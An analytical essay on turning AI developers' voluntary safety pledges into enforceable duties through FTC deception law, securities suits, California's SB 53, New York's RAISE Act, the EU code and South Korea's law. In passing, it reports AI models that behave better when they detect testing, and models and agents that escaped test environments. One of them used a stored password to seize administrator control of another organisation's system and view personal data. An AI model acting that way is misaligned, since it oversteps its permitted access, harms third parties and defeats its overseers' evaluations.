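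AI audits differ from soot audits mainly in what they measure. An engineer who doubts a soot reading can repeat it with the same equipment and compare the result with a legal limit. AI auditors have no agreed limit, and two competent teams may get different results from the same model because they presented a task to it differently. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result. Paying AI auditors for accuracy would therefore be risky, since nobody could be sure which team was accurate. It would be safer to start with facts that a second team can confirm, such as whether a monitoring system covers every internal use of a model.

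Gujarat's plants had a reason to respond to truthful audits, because the reports went to a regulator that could close the plants. Under the White House Accord, a truthful report goes to a committee of the company's own directors. The directors could delay a model or dismiss an executive, but they answer to the shareholders who would profit from an early release.

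## Legal action when a public promise proves false

A company whose board ignores its auditor may still face a regulator or a court if it has told the public something untrue. Once a company repeats a voluntary pledge to customers or investors, the ordinary laws on false statements apply to that pledge, as they do to a claim about a car's fuel consumption. These laws can make a pledge binding, but they punish deception, and a company can break a pledge without deceiving anyone.

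### When a broken promise is deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a central American consumer protection law, bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a 1983 policy statement that courts still use, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement, omission or practice as deceptive if:

- it is likely to mislead consumers;
- a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances would understand it in the misleading way;
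- it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect consumers' choices about a product.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

Suppose a developer advertises that outside experts test each of its frontier models before release, and then releases one that no outsider has tested. The claim is false, a reasonable customer would take it literally, and the FTC presumes that express claims matter to buyers. A developer that advertised only its "deep commitment to safety" would face much less legal risk, because customers don't take such a phrase as a specific claim.

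Pledges to governments fit these tests less well. A company could argue that it made the Seoul commitments to ministers, and that consumers don't choose a chatbot for its risk threshold on biological weapons. This argument is weaker if the company also advertises the pledge to the public. Anthropic, for instance, has a web page on how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. Investigators could check whether the company is "meeting" a commitment, since that describes what it does now, but almost any amount of effort would count as "working towards" one.

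A company may also change its mind. If it sincerely promised in 2023 to pause and decided in 2026 not to, it did not lie in 2023. In privacy cases, the FTC has avoided this problem by treating a promise on a website as a continuing description of what the company does. But a company can then protect itself by changing the page before it changes its conduct, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

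The FTC does object to some retroactive changes. Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading course, had promised not to share customers' personal information, but it revised its policy and rented out information collected under the old one. In 2004 the FTC alleged that this was unfair, and Gateway agreed to give up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. A customer who had signed a long contract because of a developer's safety promise might make a similar argument, though the comparison is loose, since a safety promise isn't tied to any one customer's data.

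### Facebook's order and its penalty

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception under section 5. It usually negotiates an order in which the company agrees to stop, and it can seek civil penalties if the company later breaks that order. The maximum in 2025 was $53,088 per violation, so the total can be large when a company has misled millions of people. The FTC can sometimes recover customers' money, but the Supreme Court took away its quickest way of doing so in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021).

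Facebook went through both steps. In 2011 the FTC accused it of several deceptions, including telling users they could restrict their information to friends when apps their friends used could still collect it. Facebook settled without paying a fine. The final order, of August 2012, banned it from misrepresenting the privacy of users' information and required it to have an outside assessor review its privacy practices every two years for 20 years.

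Facebook continued to let apps collect data about users' friends. Data on up to 87 million people reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, through a personality quiz. The FTC opened a new investigation when newspapers reported this in March 2018. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue according to the FTC, for breaking the order.

Few companies would ignore a penalty of that size, but it came almost seven years after the order. The assessments required by the order didn't help much, since PwC, the accounting firm that carried them out, had reported in 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they considered it inadequate, and Facebook's shares rose when newspapers reported the amount.

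An AI developer could release several generations of models between an FTC order and a penalty. The order might therefore be more useful than the threat of a fine, if it required the company to do what it had promised. For example, a developer under a 20-year order to let outsiders test its models could no longer end the practice by withdrawing its pledge.

### The investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

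The FTC has not yet reached the first step with the AI companies. It began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Ruberry (2026) reported in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the investigation became public on 30 September, the day after the White House Accord was signed.

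In October the FTC sent each company a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for information much like a subpoena. The 50-page demands require documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had received such demands, but did not name them.

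Investigators could use the marketing materials and the records on safeguards to compare what the companies told customers with what they did, as a deception case would require. But the FTC has not identified any statement that it considers false. It could also bring an unfairness case without a broken promise if consumers suffered a substantial injury that they couldn't reasonably avoid and that no greater benefit outweighed. At the end of October it was still gathering evidence and had accused neither company of breaking the law. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

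Anthropic also warned investors that its views on safety might bring "disproportionate regulatory action". The company has an interest in presenting an investigation as political, but the fear has some basis. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a federal district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in their dispute over military uses of AI. In September, an appeals court panel sided with the government in a related case over its designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. If the FTC pursued only companies that had quarrelled with the administration, the others would learn to stay on good terms with the White House rather than to keep their promises.

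### Why courts dismiss statements of values

Under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, investors can sue a company over a material misstatement without waiting for a regulator to act. A material misstatement is a false statement of fact, or a statement made misleading by what it omits, on a matter that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Investors must also prove that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it, that they relied on it when trading, and that it caused their loss.

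Broad statements of values usually fail this test because courts consider them puffery, meaning talk so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. Mark Hurd, the chief executive of Hewlett-Packard, publicly promoted the company's code of ethics, then resigned in 2010 after an internal investigation found that he had violated it. The shares fell and investors sued. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California rejected their claim, describing such a code as "inherently aspirational". The court reasoned that otherwise almost any misconduct by an executive could become securities fraud if the company had a code of ethics.

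The puffery defence, which holds that a statement was too vague for investors to rely on, rewards vague drafting. Numbers are harder to dismiss as puffery. Massey Energy, an American coal company, told investors that it put safety first and published an accident rate that compared well with the rest of its industry. After an explosion killed 29 of its miners in April 2010, shareholders alleged that the rate was false. A federal judge allowed the case to proceed in 2012, and the parties later settled for $265 million.

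### Safety statements in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic began making its safety claims to prospective investors in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal structure as "consistent with our commitment to" AI safety. A court would probably call that sentence puffery on its own, but a more specific statement in the filing carries much greater legal risk than the same statement on a website.

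Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable to people who bought the shares on offer if its registration statement contained a material misstatement when it took effect, even if nobody meant to mislead them. Buyers usually don't have to show that they read the document. Directors and the banks that sold the shares are liable too, unless they prove they took reasonable care. The statutory protection for predictions doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares to the public, although judges still give some protection to forecasts that come with specific warnings.

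Anthropic (2026) offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. Suppose the price fell to $63 after a statement about safety in the prospectus proved false. Buyers could claim up to $20 a share, or $19.6 billion if all of them had lost that much. Anthropic could reduce the amount by proving that something else had caused part of the fall. Half of $19.6 billion would still be nearly twice Facebook's penalty, and investors would not need an earlier order to make a claim.

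How exposed the company is depends on the kind of statement. The prospectus includes several specific ones, according to Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*:

| What Anthropic told investors | What could show that it was false |
|---|---|
| It has a commitment to AI safety | Very little, short of proof that its leaders didn't believe it |
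| It held off pre-training its next base model for more than a month | Computer records of training during that month |
| Four models broke out of their testing environments and reached real systems | A fifth model that had done the same |
| It found no evidence that these models had tried to evade human oversight | An internal report of such evidence |

A company can also mislead investors by presenting a past event as only a risk. In 2023 the same appeals court let investors sue Facebook for describing misuse of its users' data as something that might happen, when it allegedly knew that it already had. A developer whose models have escaped from tests would therefore be unwise to mention escapes only as a possibility. The threat of a lawsuit probably helps explain why Anthropic disclosed the four cases, which no pledge had led it to make public. In one of them, a model found a stored password,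 took administrator control of another organisation's system and viewed one person's personal data.

Critics thought Anthropic could have been franker in its IPO filing. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company played down the danger of AI and its willingness to pay for safety. According to a commentary in The State of AI, the company faced a dilemma. Using the language of its worried staff would give every plaintiff's lawyer a document to quote, but one of its senior scientists had already publicly contradicted any milder account. Chakravorti (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else. Securities law gives it no strong reason to cover those risks, since a prospectus is meant to tell investors how they might lose money.

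### Does liability make companies promise less?

A cautious company can avoid most of these lawsuits by promising less or using vaguer language. Nike's response to a lawsuit suggests that this danger is real. In the 1990s it used letters and press releases to defend working conditions in its suppliers' factories, and an activist, Marc Kasky, sued it in California for false advertising. In 2002 the state's highest court ruled that such statements could count as commercial speech, which has weaker constitutional protection than political speech. Nike then withheld its next corporate responsibility report. It settled in 2003 for $1.5 million, before any court had decided whether the statements were true.

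Because of the lawsuit, Nike stopped publishing reports for several years. When it resumed in 2005, it published a list of more than 700 factories, which outsiders could check far more easily than general assurances. Campaigners had wanted such a list for years, so the lawsuit may have contributed little to its release. Still, the case shows that a company frightened by a lawsuit can later resume reporting.

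Liability would probably discourage companies from making promises they are likely to break. Suppose, as a rough example, that a precise safety promise would bring a company $50 million in extra business, and breaking it would cost an average of $400 million in damages. The promise is worth making only if the company thinks it has less than a one-in-eight chance of breaking it. Companies that never intended to keep the promise would decline to make it, so customers could put more trust in the companies that made it. A careful company might also decline if it couldn't predict its test results. It could reduce this risk by promising things within its control, such as running a named test and publishing the result by a certain date, rather than promising a good result.

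Fear of lawsuits doesn't seem to be the main reason AI companies have weakened their promises so far. Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its promise to pause, and many safety frameworks were already vague before the FTC sent its first demand. But companies rarely disclose when lawyers have softened their wording, and some of it looks like legal caution. For example, Anthropic promises only that it will "aim to" have outsiders review its risk reports.

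Companies that say nothing are harder to hold liable than companies that make vague promises. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that a company doesn't violate the half-truth provision of Rule 10b-5 merely by staying silent about something. A developer that has never published a safety framework therefore faces less legal risk than one that published a detailed framework and failed to follow it. This is unfair to the more open company, and courts can't fix it by punishing false statements more severely. Legislators would have to require companies to publish safety frameworks.

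### Customers and victims in other countries

Suppose a hospital in Nairobi buys an AI service because its American developer promised outside testing, and the promise was false. The hospital can't sue under section 5 of the FTC Act, because only the FTC can enforce it, but the FTC could act on the hospital's behalf. Under the US SAFE WEB Act of 2006, section 5 covers deception in foreign commerce if it is likely to cause foreseeable injury in the United States or if material conduct took place there. If the developer's staff wrote the false claim in San Francisco, it would probably qualify, and the 2006 Act allows compensation for foreign victims. In 2020, Congress extended that Act only until September 2027, and nothing obliges the FTC to take up a complaint from Kenya.

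The Facebook case shows that US legal action may not compensate users abroad. About 16 million of the 87 million people affected by the Cambridge Analytica affair lived outside the United States. Facebook's $5 billion penalty went to the US Treasury, and only users in the United States could claim from a later private settlement of $725 million. Australian users got a A$50 million fund only after Australia's privacy regulator sued.

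Foreign investors are in a better position to sue than foreign customers. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the main American law against securities fraud has applied according to where people trade, not where they live. A Kenyan who buys Anthropic's shares on Nasdaq can sue much as a New Yorker can, but a foreign hospital that uses Anthropic's products can't sue under that law unless it owns shares.

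A securities regulator can penalize a company for false safety claims about its operations in another country, but it does so to protect investors rather than the people physically harmed. In January 2019 a dam belonging to Vale, a Brazilian mining company, collapsed at Brumadinho and killed 270 people. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Vale of misleading investors about the safety of its dams, partly in its sustainability reports. Vale settled for $55.9 million in 2023, but the families in Brumadinho had to seek compensation in Brazil.

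A country can also apply its own consumer law to foreign companies. The Australian Consumer Law bans misleading or deceptive conduct in trade, and it suits pledges better than section 5 does in two ways. Both the regulator and private parties can sue. The law also treats a promise about the future as misleading if the company had no reasonable grounds for it, and the company must produce evidence of those grounds. A developer that promised to pause at a certain threshold might have to show that it had a workable plan to do so.

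Australian courts applied this law to Valve, an American company that runs the online games store Steam, even though it had no office or staff in Australia and argued that Washington State law governed its agreements with customers. They did so partly because Valve had more than two million Australian accounts and kept servers in the country. The courts fined Valve A$3 million for misleading customers about refunds. The maximum fine for some false claims is now the greater of A$50 million and three times the benefit to the company. If a court can't calculate the benefit, the limit is based on turnover. Under the keep-or-break condition, a fine of three times the gain deters a risk-neutral company if the chance of detection and proof is at least one in three.

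Few countries can rely on this approach as easily as Australia. American courts generally refuse to collect another government's fines, so a regulator needs leverage at home, which means the company must have assets in the country or want to keep doing business there. Governments with smaller markets may have to act together.

Many of the people a dangerous model could harm will never have bought anything from its developer or read its promises. They would have to sue for negligence or a similar wrong, and they could cite the developer's own safety framework as evidence of the precautions it thought reasonable. But American courts sometimes decline to hear foreign victims' claims, leaving them to courts in the victims' own countries. In 1986 a judge in New York sent most of the claims over the Bhopal gas leak, which had killed thousands of people, to India. Union Carbide, the American company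 whose subsidiary ran the plant, settled there for $470 million in 1989. An AI disaster might be far larger, and according to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might not have "sufficient capacity" to cover one.

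## Laws that require companies to follow their own safety frameworks

Laws against deception can't do much about a developer that has never published a safety framework. Some governments therefore require large developers to write, publish and follow one. The state sets few technical rules itself, but it can penalise companies for breaking the rules they wrote.

The criminologist John Braithwaite proposed this idea in 1982, long before AI companies wrote safety frameworks, under the name "enforced self-regulation". In his design, each company drafts rules for its own business, and a government agency approves them or sends them back if they are too weak. The company's compliance staff look for breaches and must tell the agency about any that managers ignore. Courts can punish violations of the company's rules as violations of the law.

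Braithwaite thought companies could write rules that fit their operations better than officials could, and revise them faster. He also expected some companies to write rules that were easy to evade, so he wanted an agency to approve each company's rules. Approving thousands of rulebooks would be expensive, but only a dozen or so companies build frontier AI, so an agency would have few to review. California requires companies to write their own rules and punishes them for breaking those rules, but it doesn't require an agency to approve the rules first.

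### What California requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties apply only to companies that had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A start-up with little revenue is therefore exempt from most of the law, even if its model exceeds the computing threshold.

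A company that passes both tests has to:

- write a framework on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, publish it, follow it and review it every year;
- publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it;
- send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services;
- refrain from punishing certain employees who report dangers.

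Catastrophic risks are those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover subjects such as governance, cybersecurity and the use of national and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, though companies may redact trade secrets and security details. Each company decides how strict its framework is, so it could set a very high threshold for danger and still comply. The bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

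A company can also change its framework at any time without permission or advance notice, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

A developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited statement or "fails to comply with its own AI framework" faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature analysis. Only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties, although employees can sue over retaliation, as the law firm Steptoe explains. A customer, rival or campaign group that discovers a breach can only complain to the attorney general.

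Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. Another California Legislature analysis lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Legislators also required some kinds of incident to be reported only if they cause actual harm, and kept risk assessments of internal models out of public view.

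Critics of SB 53 mainly complain that nobody routinely checks whether companies obey it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but its description of the law is accurate. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions".

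Supporters see the law as a way of collecting evidence. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that legislators face a dilemma, because acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed. Under SB 53, companies use their expertise to design safety practices and must disclose the evidence for them, and officials learn what to require later. This is a reasonable defence of a first law. But officials learn little from disclosures they can't verify, and Ziosi and colleagues agree that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating companies' claims. (One of their co-authors has since moved to Anthropic, and one of their advisers to OpenAI.)

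### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test came within six weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework.

The Midas Project, the watchdog that had checked the Seoul deadline, accused OpenAI of breaking that framework and therefore the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes both sides. According to the Midas Project, the framework required special safeguards to prevent a model with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

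OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said the framework required the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found that the model lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report that accompanied the model. It admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

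Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that supported the law, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

A judge who agreed with the Midas Project could penalise OpenAI, while accepting OpenAI's reading would let the company decide what its own rule meant just when the rule became inconvenient. When other methods of interpretation fail, California courts read an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it. Legislators could apply the same principle to safety frameworks, which would give companies a reason to write clearly. It might also give them a reason to write less, so it would work best alongside rules on the minimum a framework must contain.

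### After the Hugging Face attack

The Hugging Face attack exposed another weakness in California's SB 53, because it fell below the law's reporting threshold. According to Mission Local, the law requires companies to report only a limited set of incidents outside evaluations, and OpenAI's agents had escaped during an evaluation. At a hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

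Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, then sued in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI had admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reported a further allegation that OpenAI had answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

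The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance provision from 1872, although SB 53 seems to fit an accusation that a company broke its own policies. The older laws have practical advantages. Under the nuisance provision, a court can order OpenAI to remove a danger. The unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which can add up quickly if a court counts each misled customer separately. It also covers business practices that break other laws, so a breach of SB 53 could still be part of such a case.

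OpenAI changed its position when it asked for a stronger law after the attack. The company had opposed SB 1047, an earlier, tougher bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and it did not support SB 53 until Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that it would have covered the attack.

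California has since started to add some of what SB 53 lacks. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety plans (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Two new laws create a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems. In November, Newsom published recommendations that the state "should set baseline standards" for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Under these recommendations, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

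These are recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. If his successor and the legislature adopt them, a company could no longer satisfy the law with a framework weaker than the state's minimum, which is close to the step Braithwaite wanted.

### New York and the federal government

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, after amendments brought it much closer to California's law. Both laws use the same revenue and computing thresholds and require large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them.

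The New York and California laws differ mainly in who supervises the companies. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services with the power to write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must also file disclosures with the state, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The new office could respond to a vague clause by writing a rule, whereas California's attorney general has to find a violation and sue. New York also requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days.

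The maximum fine under New York's RAISE Act is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Legislators originally approved $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. They also dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the final law, like California's, mostly lets companies decide whether to release such models.

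The insurance publisher IRMI explains that the act applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate "in whole or in part in New York". A company based in Paris or Beijing could therefore fall under it. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the other two.

The federal government might still override all of these state laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. But on 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration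 has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or persuade Congress to override it.

Congress was still deadlocked in August 2026, and the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law that autumn. OpenAI's head of global affairs expects one early in 2027, after the new Congress arrives. The company favours what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that later become the national standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes the state laws as a possible blueprint. A federal law modelled on SB 53 would extend the duty to follow a framework nationwide, but it could also prevent California from adopting its November recommendations if it displaced stronger state laws.

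### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act instead starts with legal duties and offers companies a voluntary code as a convenient way to show that they have met them.

The duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses such a risk. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

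Independent experts drafted the code of practice with about a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, a company whose model poses systemic risk writes a framework, implements it and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company must define measurable levels of risk and say which it will accept. It must also cover four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Before putting a model on the market, it must explain in a report to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable.

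The company still chooses its own limits, but it can't leave out an inconvenient subject, and officials see its reasoning. Signing also has legal advantages. A signatory can point to the code when the AI Office asks how it complies, and the Commission must consider commitments under the code when setting a fine. The code does not guarantee immunity, because fines are for breaking the Act, and a signatory that followed the code badly could still have broken it.

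By August 2025 about two dozen organisations had signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Cohere and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the three Chinese companies that joined the Seoul commitments was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

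A company that refuses to sign the voluntary code still has to meet the duties, and must do much of the same work without a template. Meta, which refused, has to show that it complies by "alternative adequate means". The Commission has suggested that non-signatories compare their own measures with the code and explain the gaps, and has warned them to expect more requests for information. xAI is in the same position as Meta on transparency and copyright.

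The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through outside experts, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but not these powers.

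The powers are four months old, and the Commission's record with other technology laws suggests that a first fine will take much longer. It opened proceedings against X, Elon Musk's social network, under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. In the meantime, the AI Office will probably work mostly through requests for information, which it doesn't have to publish. These requests may improve companies' conduct, but governments outside the EU won't know what the office has found.

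### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024, and its parliament passed the AI Basic Act that December. The Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, does not make the Seoul commitments legally binding and contains no general duty to follow a published safety framework.

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of systems that meet a computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Companies must also tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. Operators of "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care and lending, have further duties on explanation and human oversight.

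South Korea's AI law covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. Large foreign companies without an office in the country must appoint a local representative, whom officials can contact and, if necessary, penalise.

The maximum fine under South Korea's law is only 30 million won, about $20,000. If a company neglects its safety duties, the ministry first investigates and orders it to correct the fault, and can fine it only if it ignores the order. The government has also promised not to impose fines until at least January 2027, to give companies time to adapt and to avoid driving investment away. Officials may also expect large companies to avoid defying a ministry in public, which is plausible for Samsung or Naver but less so for a foreign developer with few Korean customers.

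### Are the fines large enough?

| Law | Main duty | Who judges | Maximum sanction | Reach over foreign companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | A court, if the attorney general sues | $1 million per violation | No exemption for companies based elsewhere, but a California court needs jurisdiction |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish a framework and follow it; file disclosures | A court, if the attorney general sues; a new office writes rules | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York |
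| EU, AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, through the code or other adequate means | The Commission, subject to appeal in EU courts | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; removal from the market | Any company offering a model in the EU; most foreign ones need a local representative |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Manage the risks of very large systems and report to the ministry | The ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000) after an ignored order | Conduct abroad that affects Korea; large foreign companies need a local representative |

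In the earlier example of the keep-or-break condition, deterring an early release took a sanction of $750 million when the chance of detection and proof was 20%, and $83 million when it was 60%. The maximum fines reach those amounts only under these conditions:

| Law | For a sanction of $750 million | For a sanction of $83 million |
|---|---|---|
| California | 750 violations | 83 violations |
| New York | About 250 violations | About 30 violations |
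| EU | Turnover of $25 billion | Turnover of about $2.8 billion |
| South Korea | 37,500 fines | About 4,200 fines |

California's SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, which is about 26 minutes' revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. The total fine therefore depends heavily on how a court counts violations. Releasing a model without the promised safeguards could count as a single violation, which would make the fine trivial for such a company, or as a separate violation for each day the model is on the market, which could bring the total to $365 million in a year. No court has yet decided this question under SB 53.

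Only the EU's fines grow with the size of the company, and the EU's power to remove a model from the market may matter even more. Suppose a model earns $2 billion a year, a fifth of it in Europe. Losing the European market for six months would cost the company $200 million, the same amount it gained from the early release in the example. The Commission would hesitate to remove a model that European hospitals and businesses relied on, so the threat is strongest before or soon after a release.

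The American laws may still influence companies. An official finding that a developer broke its safety framework would embarrass the company and could help investors or customers who sued it. Many large companies also try to obey laws with small penalties, because their staff, including their lawyers, prefer not to break the law. This is much less reassuring in the cases that matter most, when a board has to choose between keeping a safety promise and releasing a very profitable product.

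### Do these laws freeze weak promises?

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write rules that are easy to follow, as does liability for false statements. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said SB 53 basically lets a company adopt "a voluntary safety plan" of its choice, as long as it is honest about the plan and follows it.

Companies can also put their legal duties and their voluntary promises in separate documents. If the strictest promises go into the voluntary document, the law covers only the weaker ones. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later, it removed the general promise to pause from that policy. There is nothing improper about having two documents, and Anthropic gave other reasons for the change.

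A law's wording can also keep standards low. CSIS found that the most ambitious state bills had failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law". Once current practice is written into law, companies can resist further requirements by saying they already comply.

These laws also appear to raise standards, at least among the companies that had promised least. Mistral faced no penalty when it missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework. It has now signed a European code that requires a framework for any model with systemic risk, and it could be fined if it fails to manage those risks. California's requirement applies to Meta whether or not it signs a code.

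The laws have also made some vague wording riskier for companies. Before 2026, OpenAI could have ignored a complaint about an unclear sentence in its Preparedness Framework. After the Midas Project's allegation, it had to defend its interpretation publicly and faced a possible penalty, so its lawyers now have a reason to look for similar sentences. They may make those sentences stricter or only reduce OpenAI's legal risk, depending on what the law requires a framework to contain.

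The European code therefore seems more likely than SB 53 to raise standards, because outsiders chose the subjects and officials can challenge a company's reasoning. California could get much of the same benefit by setting minimum terms like those in the rewritten Amazon clause, including its limits on amendments. Companies could still promise more, though they might do so in a separate document, as Anthropic did.

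Countries with few AI experts could borrow from these laws with fairly little work. Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want proof of safety testing before a release, or incident reports when a model causes serious harm in their country. Kenya, for example, could require any large developer selling there to follow the framework it had already published for California, and to send Kenyan officials any incident report concerning Kenyan users. Kenya wouldn't have to write or approve a framework, but it would need a way to find out about breaches and a penalty that a company with few Kenyan customers would take seriously.

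## Contracts and industry bodies that can penalise a company

A pledge can also become binding without a new statute if the company signs a contract that another party can enforce, or joins an industry body that penalises members for breaking its rules. Both methods work across borders fairly easily, because a contract binds whoever signs it, wherever they are based. Clothing companies tried the contractual method on a large scale after a disaster in Bangladesh.

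### The Bangladesh Accord

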